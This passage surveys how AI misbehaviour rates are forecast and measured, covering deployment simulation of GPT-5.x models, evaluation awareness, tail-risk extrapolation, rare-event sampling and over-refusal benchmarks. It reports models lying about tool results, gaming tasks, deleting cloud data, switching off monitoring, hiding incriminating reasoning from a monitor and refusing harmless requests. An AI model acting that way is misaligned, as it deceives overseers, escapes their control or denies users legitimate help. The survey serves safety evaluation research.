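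Part of the gap comes from extremism, which accounted for three of the six misses for the Challenging Prompts. Every model scored 0.0% there, so the set could not register any change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. For changes smaller than 1.5 times, the published results show the simulation right in 8 of 14 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 9 of 14, so neither was much better than chance.

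Before release, a developer can't know which rates will change a lot, only which ones the simulation predicts will. Going by the published rates, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases, and it got the direction right in 10 of those 12. That is a good record for a release decision, but the predicted size of a change is less reliable. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted that self-harm failures would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000 turns, but in production they fell from 5.5 to 5.0.

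Forecasting the level of a rate is harder. Over 60 pairs of category and deployment, forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that roughly identifies the common ones will correlate well with the outcome. The correlation for the 20 published GPT-5.4 forecasts alone is about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's production rates unchanged as the forecast for GPT-5.4 gives a correlation of about 0.87 and a median error that is also about 1.5 times.

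The formal test came to the same verdict. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast p by its negative log-likelihood,

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

where K is the number of flagged replies among N. The score is low when the forecast made the observed count unsurprising. The simulation scored better than the guess of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the test gave no support to the hypothesis that simulation beats the guess.

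| Behaviour, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did very well on lying about tools, where it predicted a threefold rise that a guess of no change would have missed. It did badly on fabricated facts, meaning claims that the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. The overall result depends on these two common behaviours. The simulation would have had a better average than the guess of no change if fabricated facts had been left out, and a much worse one if lying about tools had been left out. Twenty categories from one release are too few to establish which predicts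 better.

Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation had lower error than a guess of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times. This comparison favours the simulation, because a guess of no change is bound to be wrong by at least 1.5 times in those categories. In the final analysis, the simulation also gave better estimates than the Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts registered before release, p was 0.13.

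### Where the errors came from

The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a behaviour first seen in GPT-5.1 in which the model uses the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but its rate tripled.

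To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own production conversations. Any difference between those replies and the real ones must come from the simulated environment, since the model and the conversations are the same. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own prefixes with its replies to GPT-5.2's prefixes, which isolates the effect of changing the conversations. Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the environment. The researchers suspect the main fault was their sampling pipeline, which differed from the one used in production, and they have since replaced it.

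With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is useful evidence on mix shift, because it means the change in what people asked when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2 moved no tracked rate by more than about that factor. But it is not a close test of wider deployment, because both samples came from the same product, only a few months apart, and left out the same kinds of traffic.

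Rates also varied within a single deployment. The median week-to-week variation was larger than the median change between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during that time. The researchers had drawn prefixes from a long window to get a broad sample, but they now think the most recent traffic might have worked better.

The check after release uses the same graders as the forecast, so a match shows only that the developer predicted how many replies the graders would flag. If the graders make the same errors both times, the forecast will look accurate even though the rate is wrong. For a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a grader that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 doubles the measured rate. OpenAI suspected this kind of error when measuring fabricated facts for GPT-5.5, because its removal of personal details from conversations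 may have caused false alarms.

Still, the check is the best feature of the method, because few safety tests make a prediction that can fail. Williams and colleagues want tests to become "forecasts with post-release scorecards". But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the simulation software had changed too much since the previous card to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. The card instead compares a simulation of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5's own traffic, and finds median errors of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Both sides of that comparison use the same conversations, so the errors measure only the quality of the simulated environment and do not test a forecast of how conversations would change.

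The forecasts of changes in the same card compare one simulation with another, which cancels errors common to both. GPT-5.6 Sol was predicted to produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. This is a sensible use of the method, which has been better at predicting whether a rate will rise or fall than at predicting the rate itself.

### Tests that look like tests

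Real conversations also have an advantage over written tests because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem known as evaluation awareness. A rate measured on a written test might then not hold in deployment, even if the test contained the right mix of cases.

Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts of the model's work came from real use or from a test. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real traffic and 5.1% of those from simulated traffic. The judge relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real traffic mostly involved users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

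A judge can identify a transcript as a test even if the model that produced it did not treat it as one, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for discussion of how it would be graded or monitored. Such reasoning appeared in 62% of runs on tests for scheming and 76% of runs on tests for reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task). It appeared in 0.12% of cases in real traffic and 0.08% in simulated traffic. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the judge identified a test 99.9% of the time, but GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in only 1.5% of runs.

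Averages over groups of tests hide a lot of variation. GPT-5.2 explicitly wrote that it was in an alignment test in about 27% of the scheming runs, but nearly all of these came from one test about sabotaging safety research, and several other tests in the group produced none. So the comparison supports replaying real traffic, but it doesn't show that the problem is severe in every written test.

Explicit remarks of this kind were rarer in simulated traffic (0.007%) than in real traffic (0.018%). A reply under the forum post by Williams and colleagues suggests this is because models tend to suspect a test when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which happens less often in a simulation without realistic tools. Low awareness can therefore result from the simulation omitting some of the unexpected events of real use, so it isn't necessarily evidence of realism.

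### A public substitute for private traffic

Only the developer can sample its own traffic, so outside evaluators have to rely on what it reports. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried to get around this with WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations that Yu and colleagues used to estimate prevalence. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publication. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models regenerate the last reply in about 100,000 of the conversations and compared the resulting rates with those in production.

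The main paper and this companion post, published on the same day, give different error figures for what looks like the same exercise.

| Where reported | Models | Behaviours | Average error, grader sees the model's reasoning | Average error, reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | All tracked | 2.44× | |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | Misalignment only | 2.5× | 3.1× |
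| Sheahan and Carroll | The same three, GPT-5 and o3 | Misalignment only | 3.6× | 4.0× |

The 2.44 figure covers disallowed content as well as misalignment, so it is not directly comparable to the 3.6. The closest match is 2.5, and according to a footnote in the post, the remaining difference comes from the two additional models. If the averages weight all models equally and nothing else differs, the forecasts for GPT-5 and o3 must have been off by a factor of about 5. The post's list of behaviours also differs slightly, adding biological risk and omitting evaluation awareness. In both sources, hiding the reasoning from the grader makes the forecasts somewhat worse, which matters because outsiders rarely see that reasoning.

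Whether WildChat is good enough depends on the use. Sheahan and Carroll call its predictions "surprisingly accurate", which is fair given how old the conversations are. But the range that covers 95% of the predictions extends to 1.04 orders of magnitude from the true rate, a factor of about 11. An auditor who measured 10 failures per 100,000 on WildChat would have to allow for a true rate anywhere from about 1 to about 110 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues also tested whether WildChat could predict which of two models would misbehave less, and it was right 63.9% of the time.

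Comparing WildChat with recent production traffic is close to an experiment on scope, since the model and the grader stay the same and only the pool of conversations changes. Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 1.75 with recent production traffic and 2.44 with WildChat. Two or three years of change in what people ask a chatbot, together with a different set of users, therefore reduced accuracy fairly modestly on average.

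The average hides a large difference between behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times larger for six behaviours tied to agents' work, such as misstating what a tool returned or claiming unfinished work as complete, than for the rest. That figure can't be on the same scale as the average of 3.6, since these six are among the eight misalignment behaviours and would have pushed the average far higher. Forecasts close to zero may also have inflated it, because dividing by them gives very large ratios. It is still believable that errors were larger for these behaviours, because little in the WildChat sample resembled a long job with tools. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of nothing but a greeting.

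Model rankings seem to change less than rates do when the pool of tasks changes. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating long artificial conversations that probe for serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll's more cautious interpretation is that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common, minor faults that also appear on WildChat prompts.

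### Types of case that the sample lacks

Everything so far concerns chat, mostly with the same users doing much the same things. The main study left out the business, API, Codex and file-attachment traffic mentioned earlier, as well as temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees and everyone who had not allowed the company to use their data. There are good reasons for these exclusions, mainly privacy and technical limits. But much of the harder work is likely to come from business customers and from companies that build products through the API, and a larger sample drawn under the same rules would still exclude their traffic.

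An analyst who knows how the mix will change can sometimes correct for it by reweighting the old cases. Each case's weight is its type's share of tasks in the new scope divided by that type's share in the old one. In the pilot described earlier, 90% of tasks were easy and 10% hard, and the wider deployment was 60% easy and 40% hard. Easy tasks therefore get a weight of 0.67 and hard tasks a weight of 4. The reweighted pilot data give a failure rate of 0.86%, which matches the rate in the wider deployment.

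Now suppose that the expansion also lets the agent make payments, which nobody could do in the pilot, and that 5% of the new tasks involve them. The other 95% keep the same proportions as before, so they are 57% and 38% of the total. If r is the failure rate on payments, the overall rate is

0.57 × 0.1% + 0.38 × 2% + 0.05 × r = 0.817% + 0.05r

The pilot provides no information about r. The weight for payments would be 5% divided by zero, and there are no payment cases from the pilot to apply it to. The overall rate could be anything from about 0.8%, if the agent never fails on payments, to about 5.8%, if it always does. Running the pilot for another year would not narrow that range.

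A task type that was rare in the old sample, rather than absent, is almost as much of a problem. If 10 of the pilot's million tasks had involved payments, each would count 5,000 times in the reweighted total, and a single failure among the ten would raise the estimate by half a percentage point. The analyst could borrow a rate from a similar task type, but the answer would then depend on a judgement about similarity instead of on the sample.

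Williams and colleagues accept this limit. They suggest that future versions could deliberately oversample risky conversations and then correct for the bias, which would help with failures too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. They add that this would not be enough if a new ability creates risks that old conversations don't bring out. They write that their results are not "evidence of robustness to any step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what a model can do.

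Users choose which work to give a model, which makes the problem worse, and random sampling does not remove this selection. People gave GPT-5.2 the work they trusted it with, so a random sample of its traffic represents that work. A more capable successor attracts jobs that people had been keeping for themselves. Simulating the successor on GPT-5.2's traffic gives a good estimate of its average rate over the existing scope, but little information about the marginal rate on the cases that an expansion adds.

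A measured rate also describes one particular version of a system. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews the public documentation of 13 companies that develop or host models, and finds that no company's documentation lets an outsider connect a published safety evaluation to the system users reach. In small trials, behaviour differed between services offering the same model (DeepSeek V3), between languages in one deployment, and over 30 days. The trials could not establish why. OpenAI can avoid the problem internally by keeping records of what it serves, but an outsider may still measure a different system, even with a perfect sample of prompts.

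### Simulated tools for agents

Traffic is hardest to replay for agents. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one job, and the result of each depends on files, networks and services that have changed since. Testers often can't recreate those conditions exactly. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would be reckless, because it could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

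Williams and colleagues address this by having a second language model simulate the tools. The simulator can consult the original run, so that an identical call gets an identical result. It can also run commands safely in a copy of the code from that time, consult a database of past tool calls, and read from network services. They tried it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is close to the rate expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in the simulator, its rates of misaligned behaviour were also close to those in the real sessions.

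This is a strong reply to the objection that agents can't be simulated, and one later result supports it. In a simulation of coding work at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol performed seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking or switching off monitoring, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI reports that monitoring of the model's real internal use showed increases of similar size. Some of the replayed sessions came from internal use of a pre-final version of Sol, so the agreement is a cross-check rather than an advance forecast.

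Measured realism has since fallen slightly. In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that simulated sessions were judged real 42.6% of the time, though the new judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was more capable and may have been better at spotting simulations. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI gives less weight to the comparison with the original traffic because several models had produced it.

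Across the simulation's 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's sessions for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than the 73 it flagged for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was slightly larger, at 57%, after excluding every task on which either model voiced suspicion that it was being tested, so openly stated awareness doesn't explain it. But some of the improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitor no longer catches, because the monitor depends heavily on the model's written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information there.

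OpenAI also warns against reading these rates as a measure of safety outside the company. Its employees are not typical customers, and the simulation includes only tasks whose conversation and workspace OpenAI can reconstruct. OpenAI often won't be able to do this for jobs that change a customer's live systems, and those jobs will probably become more common as deployment expands and people give agents wider permissions.

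## The view that the average is the wrong number for rare and severe harm

A model's average failure rate, even when estimated well by sampling real traffic, can be a poor guide when a single failure would be very serious, such as an answer that helps someone make a chemical weapon. The number of prompts may grow from thousands in testing to billions after release, so a failure that testers had almost no chance of seeing can become nearly certain. The risk may also come from a handful of prompts that cause failures far more often than the average suggests. Both problems arise even if the mix of cases after release exactly matches what testers sampled.

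### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the testers can rule out only rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. (The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.) At a rate of 0.3%, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the testers can't establish that from 1,000 runs.

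Testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63% (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000).

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

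The expected number of failures is close to the chance of at least one failure only when both are small. If the failure rate is one in a million, the expected number over a million uses is 1, but there is a 37% chance of no failures. The average is still 1 because there is also a chance of two or more.

Estimating the rate of a rare event takes even more trials than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth that size would take about 10 million runs. They compare models that are right 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, which would make 1,000 and 10 errors respectively in a million queries. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the less accurate model would have a 37% chance of a perfect score.

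These formulas treat uses as independent, which is reasonable for separate chats but less so for agents. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes agents' work from its reliability model because memory and tool use make one task depend on another. If failures cluster, the chance of at least one is lower than the table suggests, but several are more likely to occur together.

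### Three measures of risk

A test that only records whether each prompt failed discards information about near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt, sampled once, produces the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 2% would probably pass a single trial, yet it is much more dangerous than one at 0.0002%. From these probabilities, Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk for a model that receives n prompts:

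- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once. If the elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, it equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Two invented models with the same average rate show how far these measures can differ. Each model receives 100,000 prompts.

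| | Risk spread evenly | Risk in one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probabilities | 0.0005% for every prompt | 50% for one prompt, zero for the rest |
| Average rate | 5 per million | 5 per million |
| Worst-query risk | 0.0005% | 50% |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 10% | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aggregate risk | 39% | 50% |

Someone who found the bad prompt and sent it ten times would have a 99.9% chance of getting at least one failure, compared with 0.005% for any prompt sent ten times to the other model.

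Real models often resemble the second column. Kim and colleagues wrote templates for school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. On one template, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Two other models showed similar concentrations, of 86% and 81%. These are the most striking examples, and errors on some other templates were more spread out. Kim and colleagues also took a majority vote over several answers to each problem, which removes random slips and leaves the systematic errors.

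The chance of a harmful answer can also vary widely with the wording of a request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

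They also asked five small open models 313 such questions 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but over 10,000 samples it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. An automated judge scored the answers, and a judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the questions at least once even if every answer were harmless. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the questions for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the 74%.

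### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Testers with 1,000 prompts will probably not see the kind of prompt that occurs once in 100,000. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the worst prompts in the test. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. Next, they assume that for high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ follows a straight line:

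log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S is that share and a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting Q(n) back into a probability forecasts the worst-query risk among n prompts. The line used to extrapolate Q(n) also gives the behaviour frequency for any threshold. Drawing simulated prompts from the test results and the extrapolated tail estimates the aggregate risk.

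Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p by the same proportion, where p is the worst prompt's elicitation probability. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Then −log p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third at each step, the worst prompt's probability is about 4.6% among 10,000 prompts, 13% among 100,000 and 26% among a million. So a developer could forecast a serious problem from a test in which no prompt elicited the behavior more than about 1% of the time.

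The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three families as the sample grows. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has the tail that Jones and colleagues assume. The theory doesn't establish that language models fit this family. Jones and colleagues suggest that they do by analogy with how regularly a model's errors fall during training, so the line has to be judged by how well it predicts.

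### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most tests the unwanted behaviour was one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, because they could calculate the exact chance of a fixed sentence from the model's output probabilities, without repeated sampling.

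The comparison method was a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

| What they forecast | Average error, tail extrapolation | Average error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Errors are given in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The baseline did worst on behaviour frequency, because a modest error in the height of the tail produces a very large error in the share of prompts above a threshold.

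For worst-query risk, tail extrapolation came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This matters for safety because an underestimate may lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. But the probability of any exact sentence is usually tiny, and mistaking one in a billion for one in a trillion would not change a release decision.

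In a smaller experiment that came closer to measuring the harm that matters, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each answer contained a keyword essential to the dangerous instructions. Forecasts for the worst prompt were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 when using the worst prompt in the test as the forecast. The researchers kept only substances for which none of 100 initial prompts had a 50% chance of success, because those are the cases where a developer would want a forecast. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, though the experiment went up to only 10,000 prompts.

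The method also worked when nobody was trying to cause harm. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. For single questions, forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. Models may choose differently in real work than on a questionnaire.

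### Later tests

The Claude models in those tests date from 2024, and researchers have since tried the method on other models and prompts. Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of any harmful answer instead of the chance of one fixed sentence. They randomly split their 7,725 reworded questions, using 30% for testing and 70% as a mock deployment, and predicted the worst cases in the mock deployment well. But a random split puts rewordings of most questions in both sets, and the mock deployment was only 2.3 times the size of the test. The result therefore supports using better probability estimates, but it doesn't show that forecasts hold over a large increase in volume.

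Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, ran a harder test on 85,601 real user prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic. They measured the chance that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tried. The typical shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246, with no steady trend by model size.

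Those factors are for the deployment size at which each model's forecast did worst, and 44 prompts is fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used. In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum used larger test sets, each with a mock deployment ten times its size. For a similar measure of offensive replies from a small model, the forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, roughly right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. A developer can't simply add a safety margin if the direction of the error depends on the size of the test.

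They explain how a forecast can fail even when the mix of cases stays the same. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million is of a kind that nearly always causes a failure. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these, while ten billion prompts after release would contain about 100. The forecast line then describes only the ordinary prompts, whose scores may contain no information about the rare kind.

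Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model until the line fits its worst prompts. They tried this on a small model instructed to keep a password secret, where rare attack prompts usually appeared only in the mock deployment. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold and made leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, their first training runs ruined the models' ordinary replies, and a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The approach is promising for failures that developers can already sample in training, but less so for kinds they have never seen.

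Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They acknowledge that users may bring new kinds of work and that attackers may adapt to the model, which the attackers in their experiments did not do. An attacker who learns from each reply can choose the next prompt accordingly, and may reach the worst prompts long before the forecast predicts. Checking that the two sets of prompts look alike gives little protection, because Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any chosen amount in their worst cases. In their construction, a deployment of a million prompts differs from the test only in that two prompts in a million come from a more dangerous kind.

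### Rare failures in sampled traffic

Deployment simulation can also miss rare failures because it samples too few conversations. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would contain 0.1 such failures on average, so it would miss the problem about 90% of the time. A billion conversations after release would contain about 100 failures.

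The search for new types of misbehaviour had a much higher threshold. With about 700,000 sampled turns from GPT-5.4, it should have found any new type that affected at least 3 in 100,000 turns (0.003%), provided the audit noticed every type that appeared ten times or more. A new type that affected 1 in 100,000 turns would have been below this threshold.

Stratified sampling can help measure rare failures. The developer oversamples risky conversations and then corrects for the bias. Suppose failures occur in one in 10 million conversations, and a filter picks out the riskiest 0.1% of conversations, which include all of the failures. The failure rate within this slice is one in 10,000, so a million conversations drawn from it would contain about 100 failures. Multiplying the slice's rate by 0.1% gives the overall rate.

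This depends on the filter, which would have to screen a billion conversations to collect a million risky ones. If it caught only half of the failures, the estimate would be half the true rate. A second sample of a million conversations from the remaining traffic would probably contain no failures, but that would only put an upper limit of three in a million on the rate there, 30 times the true overall rate. Stratified sampling therefore works well for dangers the developer knows how to recognise.

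Importance sampling applies the same correction to a model's answers. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. A harmful answer that the original gives a thousandth as often counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their results matched those of brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, and Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that estimating elicitation probabilities directly could make the forecasts of Jones and colleagues more precise.

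*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. The researchers keep the prompts that produce the longest answers, generate variations of them, and repeat. If they keep the tenth with the longest answers at each of three stages, the remaining prompts represent one in 1,000 of the original distribution. This can take as few as 200 evaluations, but the prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers. Eshra and colleagues say that the probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

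### Where the average still works

For frequent, minor harms, the average remains the right guide. At GPT-5.4's production rate for harassment, 100 million turns would contain about 63,400 harassing replies, and cutting the average rate by a third would spare users about 21,000 of them. The chance of at least one such reply is effectively 100% for any model with a remotely similar rate, so a developer can't use that chance to choose between such models. A random sample of 700,000 turns would also measure the average rate to within about 10%.

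The average still has some use for severe harm. If a model answers n independent prompts from a fixed mix once each, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − R)ⁿ, where R is the average rate, regardless of how the risk is spread among prompts. The 50% in the earlier table applies to a batch known to contain the bad prompt exactly once. For a fresh batch drawn from the same mix, the chance is 39%, the same as for the model with evenly spread risk. A developer who knew R accurately could therefore calculate the chance of a catastrophe, but they can't measure R with an ordinary sample when nearly all the failures come from prompts too rare to appear in it.

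The plain failure rate is also misleading because it counts all failures equally, but developers can correct this by weighting failures by severity. A failure that occurs once in 10 million turns and does a million times as much damage as a harassing reply would barely change the plain rate, but it would contribute about 160 times as much expected harm as all the harassment.

Even with a perfectly accurate weighted average, the developer would not know where the failures come from. If a few recognisable prompts cause most of them, the developer may be able to block those prompts or retrain the model on them, and has a strong reason to do so before users begin to share them. If the risk is spread thinly over all prompts, there is nothing specific to block, and the developer has to make the whole model safer or limit how much people use it.

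## How refusal rates change with borderline and hostile prompts

A developer that can recognise dangerous prompts can train its model to refuse them or add a filter that blocks them. Either measure will also stop some harmless requests, and hostile users will look for ways around it. A refusal rate measured on plainly harmful requests therefore doesn't show how often the model refuses people who mean no harm, or how well its safeguards hold up against someone trying to defeat them.

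### Harmful and harmless requests

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reports separate results for harmful, harmless, ambiguous and multi-turn requests. The model responded safely to 99.78% of plainly harmful requests and refused 0.23% of harmless ones. The harmless requests all touched on sensitive topics, and most of the mistaken refusals concerned areas such as chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released two months earlier, had refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

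Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, that Opus 4.5 has the same rates in deployment as in the test, and that every safe response to a harmful request is a refusal. Out of a million requests, the model would correctly refuse about 998 and wrongly answer 2. It would also refuse about 2,300 harmless requests, so about 70% of its refusals would be mistakes. The real share would probably be lower, because everyday requests are less sensitive than the ones in the test. Its overall refusal rate would be 0.33%, the same as that of a model that answered every harmful request and refused 0.33% of the harmless ones. A high score on harmful requests alone is no more informative, since a model that refused everything would score 100%.

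Researchers began to measure mistaken refusals systematically in 2023, when Röttger and colleagues released XSTest. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running computer program), and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. For OR-Bench, released in 2024, Cui and colleagues used language models to write about 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. They found that models that refused more harmful prompts usually refused more harmless ones too. A developer could therefore improve a model's score on one kind of prompt by accepting a worse score on the other.

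Developers now rely mostly on larger private test sets and report safety and helpfulness together. OpenAI plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones, and reports that GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on the combination. It calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that one measure improved without the other getting worse. OpenAI also checks for excessive or judgmental caveats, which a simple count of refusals would miss. Such a count can also miss safe behaviour, because some deployed systems redirect the user without refusing, as *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* found in one of its trials.

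The benign refusal rates in system cards may still understate how often users' harmless requests are blocked, because they often describe the model without all its filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic ran that test on Mythos 5.1, which has more permissive safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The general public gets Fable 5.1, which has the same weights but stricter classifiers (separate programs that detect dangerous content). Anthropic acknowledges that these classifiers will still block some harmless and borderline uses. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's.

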